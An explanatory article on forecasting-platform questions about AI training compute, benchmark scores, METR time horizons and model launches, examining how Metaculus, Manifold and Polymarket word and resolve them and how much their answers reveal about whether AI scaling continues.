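# Forecasting-platform questions on training compute, benchmark scores and model releases as tests of AI scaling

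## Scaling, and how forecasting platforms ask and settle questions

Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more compute, data and parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). It has been the main method behind large language models since about 2020. Forecasting platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to future events and later find out how accurate they were. Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, three of the best known, host dated questions on how large AI training runs will get, when models will reach a given test score and when the next generation will launch. People often cite the forecasts as evidence on whether scaling will continue. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what scaling is and partly on how the platforms word and settle their questions.

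### Scaling and the argument over returns

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, is about three hundred times larger.

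The case for scaling rests on a regularity in how language models improve with training compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as a power of compute: L ∝ C^(−0.05). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Researchers at DeepMind refined this in 2022, finding that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion and that many large models of the time were trained on too little data for their size.

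Diminishing returns are part of the trend, since each equal proportional gain requires ten times as much training input as the one before. A scaling wall would be a point after which more training input brings much less improvement than expected from past trends.

Most people do not care about loss for its own sake, so they turn to benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions and the share that a model answers correctly. Benchmarks let people compare models, but scores do not rise smoothly with compute. A score can sit near chance through several generations of models, climb steeply, then flatten near the top because the test has no harder questions left. Flattening of this kind is weak evidence that scaling has reached a limit.

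People who expect scaling to stall argue that good human-written text is finite and that each further tenfold increase strains budgets and power supplies. They also cite press reports from late 2024 that some laboratories' newest large models had improved less than their makers hoped. Others usually reply that the trend has held through many tenfold increases, and that synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on checkable tasks provide new material to train on. Models also improve when they compute for longer while answering, which complicates the dispute because these gains don't require a larger training run. Capabilities have kept rising since 2024, but people still disagree about how much of the rise comes from scaling.

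### A question from wording to settlement

A threshold question asks whether a quantity will reach a stated level by a stated date. An invented example is "Will any developer train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP before January 1, 2028?" Any logged-in Metaculus user could propose this question, and moderators would decide whether to run it and edit the text.

A question is settled by its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome, rather than by its title. For the invented question, the criteria have to cover whether an outside estimate of the compute is good enough, since developers of the largest models seldom publish their own figure, and whether later fine-tuning adds to the total. For a question about a model launch, they have to allow for a company giving its next model an unexpected name. Most questions also name a resolution source, the page, database or leaderboard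 used to determine the outcome. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of estimated training compute that would suit the invented question. A question about benchmark scores would more likely name a leaderboard, which its operators may close before the question is due to be settled.

Metaculus' *FAQ* defines some phrases for all questions. "Before January 1, 2028" means before the first moment of that day in UTC. A "credible source" can be a news article, academic work or a public statement by a body with specific knowledge, but generally not an unsourced blog or social media post. A question's background text is meant to help forecasters, and administrators do not use it to resolve the question, except in rare or older cases where the resolution criteria are not sufficient on their own.

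Forecasters can enter predictions from the open date to the close date. The resolution date, when the outcome should be clear, is often a guess. If a laboratory announces a run of 10^27 FLOP in March 2027, nine months early, Metaculus moves the effective close back to a time when the answer was still uncertain, and forecasters keep only the points they had earned by then. This prevents people from collecting points by entering 99% after the news.

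A yes/no question also needs a practical way to resolve NO. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A clear news report would have settled it YES, but showing that no such loss had happened anywhere would have taken an unreasonable amount of research, so the administrators closed the question without an answer. They reasoned that if such questions can only resolve YES or go unscored, experienced forecasters will learn to lean towards YES. Their policy is therefore to leave these questions unscored even if the event happens. Questions about training runs raise a similar problem, because a laboratory can pass a threshold without announcing it. The criteria have to state that the question resolves NO if no qualifying run is reported, or name a source whose list will be used to settle it.

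The same subject can take several forms. The examples here are again invented.

| Form | Example | What a forecaster enters | What it settles to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Will a training run exceed 10^27 FLOP before 2028? | One probability | YES or NO |
| Numeric | How many FLOP will the largest run of 2027 use? | A probability distribution over a range | A value, or "above" or "below" the range |
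| Date | When will a model first score 90% on a given benchmark? | A probability distribution over dates | A date, or "later than" the last date on offer |
| Multiple choice | Which company will top a given leaderboard at the end of 2027? | Probabilities that sum to 100% | One option |

The range of answers a numeric question allows deserves more attention than it usually gets. When Metaculus asked how high core US inflation would go in 2021, the range stopped at 6.5% and the question settled as "above 6.5". Forecasters could assign probability above that limit, but the settled answer does not record how far above it inflation went. For a quantity that can grow tenfold in a few years, setting the upper limit too low would lose most of the information the question was meant to collect.

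Metaculus also lets authors put several separate questions on one page as a question group. One use is the deadline ladder, a set of questions asking whether the same event will happen by successive deadlines, such as "by 2026", "by 2027" and "by 2028". Each question gets its own forecasts and score. Since people can answer some questions and skip others, the pooled probability for a later deadline could in principle be lower than for an earlier one.

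### Metaculus

Metaculus asks people to state probabilities directly, without trading. Most forecasters are unpaid, though some tournaments offer prize money and Metaculus employs professional forecasters for certain projects. The site combines the forecasts into a single number called the community prediction. It keeps each person's most recent forecast, gives newer ones more weight and takes the median, so one extreme forecast has little effect when many people have answered.

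The community median can jump when a question has few forecasters, as an example from Metaculus shows. Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins the next day at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. Two days later Bailey withdraws, and it drops to 50%. The median has fallen 20 points although nobody has changed their mind. Such withdrawals are routine because, by default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update or reaffirmation. A small move in the community median on a quiet AI question may therefore reflect a change in who is forecasting.

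Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They can resolve a binary question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. They use "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and "Annulled", an option since April 2023, when the facts are clear but the question's wording didn't cover them or rested on an assumption that turned out false. Questions resolved as Ambiguous or Annulled close without an answer, and nobody gets a score. A question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" closed without an answer because researchers define ignition differently. So did one on the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022, because the annual Microsoft report it relied on left out the figure that year.

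If a question's source disappears, administrators look for a functional equivalent and may annul the question if they find none. If the source changes its methods, they accept the new numbers when they judge the change minor. If the change is substantial, they use the old method's results if those still exist. Otherwise they try another source with similar estimates, and they annul the question as a last resort. The question's text can override these default rules. If it doesn't, a staff judgement about whether a change was "minor" can decide the outcome. For questions it considers exceptionally important, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council in advance, a person or panel whose decision settles the question.

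### Manifold

Traders on Manifold use mana, a play currency that they cannot turn into cash. Manifold's *FAQ* explains that a YES share pays one mana if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, so the price serves as the traders' combined forecast. When the market shows 75%, traders will pay up to 75 mana for a possible 100. If shares cost 0.50 mana, someone who believes the chance of YES is 60% expects to gain 0.10 mana on each one, and their buying pushes the price up. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of a trade when no user's order does. If the market has little mana in its pool, one trader can move the displayed probability a long way.

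Anyone can create a market on Manifold, and the creator normally decides how it resolves. James, one of the site's three founders, presented this as a deliberate break with older platforms when he introduced Manifold on the Effective Altruism Forum. Creators may use their own judgement, so Manifold can host questions that Metaculus would reject as matters of opinion, including whether AI progress has "hit a wall". Creators also often add clarifications while a market is open, typically after a trader asks about a case that the description missed, so prices before and after a clarification may refer to slightly different questions.

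Moderators can overrule a market's creator, but Manifold tells them to correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong and to leave alone one that is defensible, "even if poorly". A creator who profits from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. If the creator has disappeared and the result is unclear, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation. If they can't, they resolve the market N/A. Traders then get their mana back, and those who had already sold at a profit lose that profit, which sometimes leaves them with a negative balance.

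Creator resolution has had critics from early on. Under the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a member of the Manifold team defended it and was "not yet convinced" that the problem called for a redesign, while accepting that it drove some users away. Another comment in the thread called most Manifold markets "probably too imprecise and ambiguous". For a question on AI scaling, the creator's habits therefore matter as much as the text. A loosely worded question can work better than its wording suggests if its creator is careful and has a record of fair resolutions.

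### Polymarket and the UMA oracle

Polymarket traders use real money, in the form of dollar-backed crypto tokens, and a winning share pays $1. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, describe how the exchange can match a $0.60 bid for YES with a $0.40 bid for NO and turn the combined dollar into one share of each. Markets with several outcomes are bundles of these yes/no pairs, and the YES prices should add up to $1, but they don't always. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made a profit of about $40 million from mispricing within and between markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025.

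Users can suggest markets, but Polymarket creates them and writes the rules, which name a resolution source, an end date and the treatment of edge cases. For settlement it relies on UMA (Universal Market Access), a separate blockchain protocol. UMA runs an oracle, a mechanism that brings facts about the outside world onto a blockchain. The oracle is "optimistic" in that it accepts an answer unless someone puts up money to challenge it. Polymarket sets out the procedure in these steps:

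1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If the proposal is right and nobody disputes it, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong, or too early, loses it.
2. A challenge window of two hours opens. If it passes without a dispute, the proposal stands and the market resolves.
3. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. The first dispute starts a new round, with a fresh proposal and a fresh window.
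4. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's own token. After a debate of 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord, they vote for about 48 hours.
5. The market resolves according to the vote, and holders of winning shares redeem them for $1 each.

A disputed market takes four to six days to settle. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), token holders vote by committing to a sealed answer and later revealing it, and those who vote incorrectly forfeit tokens. The oracle can return YES, NO or an even split.

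Most markets never get past step two. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, rebuilt the record from blockchain logs up to 30 November 2025 and found 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Of those disputes, 253 were against a replacement request, the stage from which a question can go to a vote. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, used Polymarket's own data feed and counted 558 disputed events among 140,582, or 0.4%, as of October 2025. Kota gives a rate of about 1.5% for UMA's proposals. The three figures count different things, but disputes are rare by all of them. Disputes are less rare when measured by money, since Wen and colleagues put the trading volume in disputed events at $972 million.

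Polymarket says anyone can propose an answer. Nechepurenko points out that a newer version of the oracle contract can restrict proposing to approved addresses, and that the historical record does not show when the restriction applied. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the proposals on the newest route and five made 71%, though several addresses may belong to one owner. Among settled questions, 99.9% of first proposals that month matched the final result. Another UMA contract, examined in OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, has a permissioned resolver settle undisputed requests and still sends disputed ones to the vote.

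Some markets are hard to settle because an ordinary word that seemed clear when trading opened turns out to be ambiguous. Traders exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, traders disputed both answers, and the vote settled the market as "No". *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that a market on a peace deal with Iran stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent", a word used in the market's rules.

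Critics object to the voters as well as to the wording. Votes count in proportion to tokens, and the procedure Polymarket describes does not stop someone with a large position in a market from voting on it. Saguillo and colleagues warn that resolutions can be influenced because voting power is concentrated among large UMA holders. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reported in July that two traders had sued Polymarket over a "No" resolution in a market on whether the company Strategy had sold Bitcoin. The traders say Strategy had disclosed the sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that the resolution process is open to manipulation.

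Wen and colleagues report that UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the charge of manipulation in the suit case. The standard defence is economic, and Kota describes a design in which buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting it. This defence applies to an outsider who starts with no tokens, but it is weaker against holders who already own a large share, or when few others vote.

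Wen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that most votes are reasonable. They gave language models the rules of 259 disputed markets and had them search only for information from before the vote. The best model reached the same answer as UMA in 232 markets, or 90%. The models may have found the traders' own arguments online, so the agreement is not fully independent, but it would be unlikely if large holders regularly voted against the evidence. The models were poor at predicting from the rules alone which markets would be disputed. The best scored 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports. Poor results from four models are weak evidence for that, but they suggest that careful drafting of the rules offers only limited protection against disputes.

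Polymarket can also publish "additional context" after trading has begun, as long as this does not change the fundamental intent of the question. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications on 1,350 questions, or fewer than 1% of questions.

A trader who buys YES is therefore betting both that the event will happen and that the process will settle the question as YES. If a share still costs 95 cents when everyone agrees that the event has occurred, the missing five cents may reflect doubt about the wording or the cost of tying up money until the payout.

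### The Brier score

Once questions have settled, the usual measure of accuracy for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. With the outcome written as 1 for YES and 0 for NO, a forecast of 80% earns:

- if the answer is YES, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if the answer is NO, (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by entering the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who enters 80% can expect a score of 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 95% can expect about 0.18.

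A Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecasters. Everybody gets low (good) scores on near-certain questions, and forecasts made a day before the outcome usually beat those made a year before. Two platforms' scores are comparable only if they cover the same questions at the same dates. For questions on all subjects that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction, about what a forecaster would get by putting 67% on the right answer every time.

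## What makes a forecasting question a test of scaling

A forecasting question tests scaling only to the extent that one answer is more likely if larger training runs still improve models than if they don't. If everyone expects OpenAI to release a new model next year in either case, a forecast of 98% will probably earn an excellent Brier score, but the release will give nobody a reason to change their mind about scaling.

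### The likelihood ratio

Suppose YES has probability p if scaling continues and q if it has hit a wall. The ratio p/q is the likelihood ratio of a YES, and Bayes' rule uses it to update a person's odds:

odds on continued scaling after a YES = odds before × p/q

After a NO, the multiplier is (1 − p)/(1 − q). The table gives the results for someone who starts at even odds.

| Question | p | q | Likelihood ratio of YES | Belief in continued scaling after YES | After NO |
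|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy threshold | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Hard threshold | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% | 34% |

With the easy threshold, a YES resolution raises even odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. A NO resolution multiplies even odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which lowers the probability to 20%.

An easy threshold might be a training run slightly larger than the present record within two years. YES is weak evidence for scaling because it was fairly likely even if scaling had stalled, while NO would be surprising if scaling had continued. A hard threshold might be a test score far above the current best. Reaching it would be strong evidence for scaling, but missing it would be much weaker evidence against, since the chance of reaching it was only 50% even if scaling continued. Sceptics who cite a missed ambitious target and enthusiasts who cite a modest target that a laboratory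 met are both relying on the less informative outcome.

For someone who starts at even odds, the answer shifts their belief by half the gap between p and q on average. That is 15 percentage points for the easy threshold and 22.5 for the hard one. If p and q are equal, the answer has no bearing on scaling, however carefully worded the question is.

The values of p and q are judgements about two hypothetical worlds, so people who accept the same resolution can still disagree about them. Someone who thinks laboratories can raise a score by training on similar exam questions will set q higher than someone who trusts the benchmark, and so will learn less from a YES resolution.

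Settlement errors also weaken the evidence, especially from the questions that would otherwise be most informative. If one question in twenty settles the wrong way, p for the hard threshold stays at 0.5 but q rises from 0.05 to 0.095, so the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 5. The likelihood ratio for the easy threshold hardly changes.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of many questions together is valid only if their answers are independent given whether scaling has continued, and the answers to AI questions seldom are. One strong model can settle a dozen benchmark questions in a week, and those answers are then closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

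### Spending, capability and schedules

In scaling, companies pay for chips and power, use them to train larger models, find that the models are more capable, and release them. The dispute over a scaling wall is about whether larger training runs still produce more capable models. The usual kinds of forecasting question test other steps in this process.

Questions about training compute test whether companies keep investing in larger training runs. Companies would probably do so for a while even after larger runs stopped producing much better models, since they order chips and power years ahead and may not discover the problem until they have trained the larger model. Over a year or two, a YES is therefore almost as likely if scaling has stopped working as if it hasn't. Over five years the two probabilities differ more, because investors are unlikely to keep paying for disappointing models.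 A NO is also hard to interpret, since an electricity shortage could hold back training runs that would have produced better models.

Benchmark questions test a model's capability, whatever produced it. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and resolved YES on 28 August 2025. OpenAI could have passed 74% with a larger training run, better data, a more efficient method or a model that reasons for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that a recent acceleration in benchmark results roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning consumes training compute, so some of this change counts as scaling, but longer reasoning at the time of answering does not count.

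Questions about launch dates test a company's schedule. A Metaculus question by the user H559 (2023) on when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 would have resolved the same way however capable the model was. A company whose large training run has disappointed may delay the launch, or it may give a well-known name to a weaker model. Wildeford's *GPT-5* suggests that OpenAI probably did the latter, having stopped trying for a large improvement and given in to pressure to release something called GPT-5. If that is right, a launch can be slightly more likely if scaling has stalled than if it hasn't.

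None of these questions alone tests the return on compute. A direct test would need the compute and capability of the same model, and a prediction fixed in advance. A hypothetical example is "If Epoch AI lists a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP before 2028, will it score at least as high on a named benchmark as the published trend line for smaller models predicts?" The question would close without an answer if no such model appeared. It would still depend on an outside estimate of compute and on a benchmark where scores could still rise, but a lack of chips or a late launch could not easily explain a NO.

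### "Plateau" and "diminishing returns"

Some question writers have asked directly about a slowdown. Metaculus' question group *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* opened on 6 May 2024 and was due to resolve on 1 September 2025. On 22 February 2025, forecasters gave a 3% chance of a plateau for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 8.5% each for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2 Ultra.

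When a forecast is this low, people can learn little from a NO, and only a YES would have forced a large change in belief. Someone who agreed with the 3% but saw a 50% chance of a scaling wall could lower that chance to no less than 48.5% after a NO. Whatever their starting belief, the drop could not exceed 3 percentage points.

Traders on Lars Doucet's Manifold market *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?* seemed much more pessimistic, judging by its title. The market had 252 traders and a price of 41% on 19 April 2025. The price was the same on 24 May, and the market was due to stay open until 2027. Doucet planned to plot GPT-5's capabilities on all quantifiable metrics against the cost of training and running it. The market would resolve YES if the model was "clearly getting more expensive faster than it's getting better", or if gains had slowed significantly compared with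 earlier generations. It would resolve NO if the result was ambiguous.

Several traders pointed out that, under the known scaling laws, returns have been diminishing all along. One of them asked how the market would resolve if the scaling laws stayed the same. Doucet answered that if their overall form held, the market "still resolves YES", even if the coefficients changed somewhat. It would resolve NO only if GPT-5 departed from the established pattern, perhaps through a new paradigm.

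The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that "diminishing returns" should instead mean that a larger model performs worse than the known power laws predict. This is close to what most people mean by a scaling wall, and it is the better definition for testing whether there is one, because it distinguishes a break in the trend from the large increases in compute that the trend always required for further gains.

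If GPT-5 had fallen exactly on the power law, there would have been no diminishing returns by Gwern's definition. The Metaculus answer would have been NO on any ordinary reading of "plateau", since a model on the trend line is still better than its predecessor, but Doucet's market would have resolved YES. A forecaster could therefore have put 3% on the Metaculus question and 95% on Doucet's without contradiction, and anyone who quoted Doucet's price as the chance of a scaling wall would have presented an unlikely event as a likely one.

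The low price of 41% is harder to explain. Few people expected the model to do better than the scaling laws predicted, so the clarification should have pushed the price towards 100%. Traders may have acted on the title without reading the comments. They may also have expected the result to be ambiguous and the question therefore to resolve NO. OpenAI was unlikely to publish its training costs, and the price it charges developers, which someone proposed in the comments as a substitute, also reflects competition and profit margins.

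A deeper problem with Doucet's rule is that "faster" requires comparing dollars with capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about AI "hitting the wall" need an interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. No such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but a five-point rise may reflect a huge advance or a trivial one. Lewis also lists returns to scale among the things that cannot be learned from this kind of data.

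A companion market by Doucet has the same problem. Manifold's *What will the aggregate improvement of GPT5 be over GPT4* resolves to a number capped at 300, where 100 means no change. In April 2025 its three traders expected 157. Under the description, Doucet would calculate the percentage change on each of five benchmarks and average the changes. The worked example instead averages the scores first, so a rise from 50 to 75 gives 150. The two methods can produce different results. If a model rises from 10 to 50 on one test and from 90 to 100 on another, the average score also goes from 50 to 75, and the second method gives 150. The first gives about 306, which is over the cap.

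An author can also build a slowdown into the question by accident. Manifold's *Will the highest-scoring LLM on Dec 31, 2026 show <10% improvement* (2025) compares the best average score at the end of 2026 with the best from 2025, on five benchmarks that include MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (coding). Its probability was 59% in September 2025, based on two people's trades. The leading models had already scored above 90% on MMLU. If the best 2025 average is above about 91%, a 10% improvement would require a score over 100%, so the market has to resolve YES. This would happen with or without a scaling wall, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

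### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with more natural units, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled professionals on most of the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent has a two-hour horizon, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. This does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, and it is usually several times faster than a person.

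The horizon has grown exponentially, so people summarise its growth as a doubling time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted a possible acceleration since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The latest estimate, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), is about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. On METR's new, harder tasks, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

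This is strong evidence against a plateau in capability on such tasks. It is weaker evidence about how much each extra unit of compute helps, because METR plots horizons against release dates. If companies doubled their spending every few months, horizons could grow quickly even as each extra unit of compute helped less and less. The post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that progress this fast may depend less on scaling compute than people thought. It also considers whether the growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and the doubling time will return to seven months. METR's November figure shows no sign of that slowdown.

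In 2025 the Manifold user plex created a market on whether progress would slow, *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*. A YES required the doubling time to stay above six months for at least four months before 2026. The long-run doubling time was about seven months, so a return to the old trend could have produced a YES. The market therefore tested whether a recent acceleration would last, and a YES was compatible with scaling continuing as it had from 2019 to 2024.

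The wording allowed at least two calculations, and traders argued over them for months. One trader compared OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, with GPT-5, released in August. Their horizons were 94 and 138 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, so this trader thought the market should already have resolved YES. Another compared GPT-5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of six months earlier, which had a horizon of 56 minutes. GPT-5 had more than doubled that, so by this calculation the four-month count had to start again.

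The price on Manifold was 79% on 14 October 2025 and 84% on 2 November. On 30 November plex adopted the six-month comparison and apologised for not having specified the mathematics. By 7 February 2026 the price had fallen to 18%. The clarification was probably only part of the reason. One trader had calculated that a model would need a horizon of about 220 minutes by early December to keep the market from resolving YES. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and on 19 December METR added it to its results with a horizon of 289 minutes.

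METR then revised its time horizon estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*, raising GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes and o3's from 94 to 121. This shortened the doubling time between the two models from 6.7 months to 4.5 and removed the first trader's case for YES, although neither model had changed. Revisions can also make progress look slower. In a later market on the doubling time for 2026, a trader on Manifold pointed out that higher estimates for late 2025 have this effect because they raise the starting point.

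Long-run doubling times are more robust than comparisons of two models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A question about the trend over several years is therefore safer than one about whether a model will exceed a particular horizon, such as 20 hours.

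Questions of the second kind are still popular. On 1 February 2026, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* showed a 71% chance of a horizon above 16 hours and a 53% chance of one above 20 hours. Three months later, METR added a warning that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the problem for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of the tasks, so the estimate depended on the few long ones that remained.

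The time horizon is not an interval scale either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid doubling may only reflect horizons passing through the 2-to-30-minute range, rather than faster improvement in the models.

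METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR stresses that they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This difference matters a great deal for predictions about automation, but less for a test of scaling, because a narrow measure can still reveal a break in the trend as long as the tasks stay comparable.

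### Two readings of GPT-5

The Metaculus group and the traders in Doucet's market had been waiting for GPT-5, and people disagreed about it from the first week. The computer scientist Cal Newport found it "just fine". In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he argues that the leaps in GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. After GPT-4, companies kept enlarging their models but gained less from it. They turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task, and Newport expected this to bring narrower improvements. He also cites the critic Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

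Epoch AI compared the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found large gains in both. For each generation, it chose benchmarks that people were citing at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with, then measured the rise in percentage points. It couldn't use the same benchmarks throughout because later models scored close to full marks on most of the tests where GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score. Epoch AI acknowledges that the selection is subjective. The selection also favours large gains, since models have the most room to improve on tests that their predecessors failed. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, but it can't establish that the two improvements were equally large.

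Epoch AI's other comparison uses METR's time horizons, which avoid the change of tests. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. That looks like a mild slowdown, though Epoch AI considers both figures consistent with the long-term trend. METR later lowered its estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's to 214, which makes the second leap about 61-fold. METR did not revise its estimate for GPT-3, and using that older figure shrinks the first leap to about 23-fold, so the second leap becomes the larger one. Neither pair of numbers deserves much weight. About half of the original 25-fold gain (on a logarithmic scale) also lay below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

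Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, then more than two years old, while most users compared it with models from the previous few months. Wildeford made the second comparison and found that GPT-5 failed to beat Grok 4 on two tests of abstract reasoning and that its gains in difficult mathematics were in line with the trend. Two weeks after the launch, Greenblatt (2025) took a middle position in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writing that progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, at least in software engineering, but without very large jumps. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons would reach eight hours by then, and GPT-5 fell far short of that.

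Later events, including a doubling time of 3.6 months in late 2026, count strongly against Newport's broader suggestion that AI might not get much better for a while. The narrower claim about pretraining could still be true, because a laboratory can make up for weaker returns on pretraining with better returns on another kind of training.

GPT-5 was a poor test of that claim anyway, because people disagreed about whether it was a larger model. Greenblatt counted it among several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion under *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, commenters argued from the premise that it was not much larger. One side said this proved massive diminishing returns on investment, because OpenAI must have tried to build something bigger and failed. The other side replied that OpenAI had better unreleased models, and that the computing power for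 a much larger run did not exist yet. If the reply is correct, GPT-5 shows little about the return on a large increase in training compute, because OpenAI had not yet made one.

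## Questions about the largest training runs

People could disagree about whether GPT-5 was a larger model because OpenAI had not published its training compute. Questions about record training runs have the same problem. Their answers usually depend on an outsider's estimate, so it matters a lot which estimates the resolution criteria accept.

### What the wordings leave open

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021, with separate parts for several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 1.2 million petaFLOPS-days. The title's phrase "an AI experiment" could mean a single run or all the runs in a project. The title also doesn't specify whether a run counts from the day it finishes or the day its developer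 announces it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a six-month gap between the end of a run and its announcement changes the record by a factor of about 2.2.

One of the recorded answers later changed. In October 2024 Metaculus showed the first part as settled at 321,000 petaFLOPS-days and the second at 31,700. A maximum "ever used" cannot fall as the dates get later, so at least one of these figures was wrong. By January 2025 Metaculus showed 13,500 for the first part, about a twenty-fourth of the earlier answer. The old answer was far above the middle half of the community's forecasts, which made a good forecast look like a bad miss. The new answer fell inside that range, but the community's displayed scores did not change.

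A later question group, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022), uses plain FLOP. The word "estimated" is an improvement because the true figure may stay unknown, but the title does not specify whose estimate counts. The group is due to close in 2123 and will probably outlast whatever database is used to resolve its early questions.

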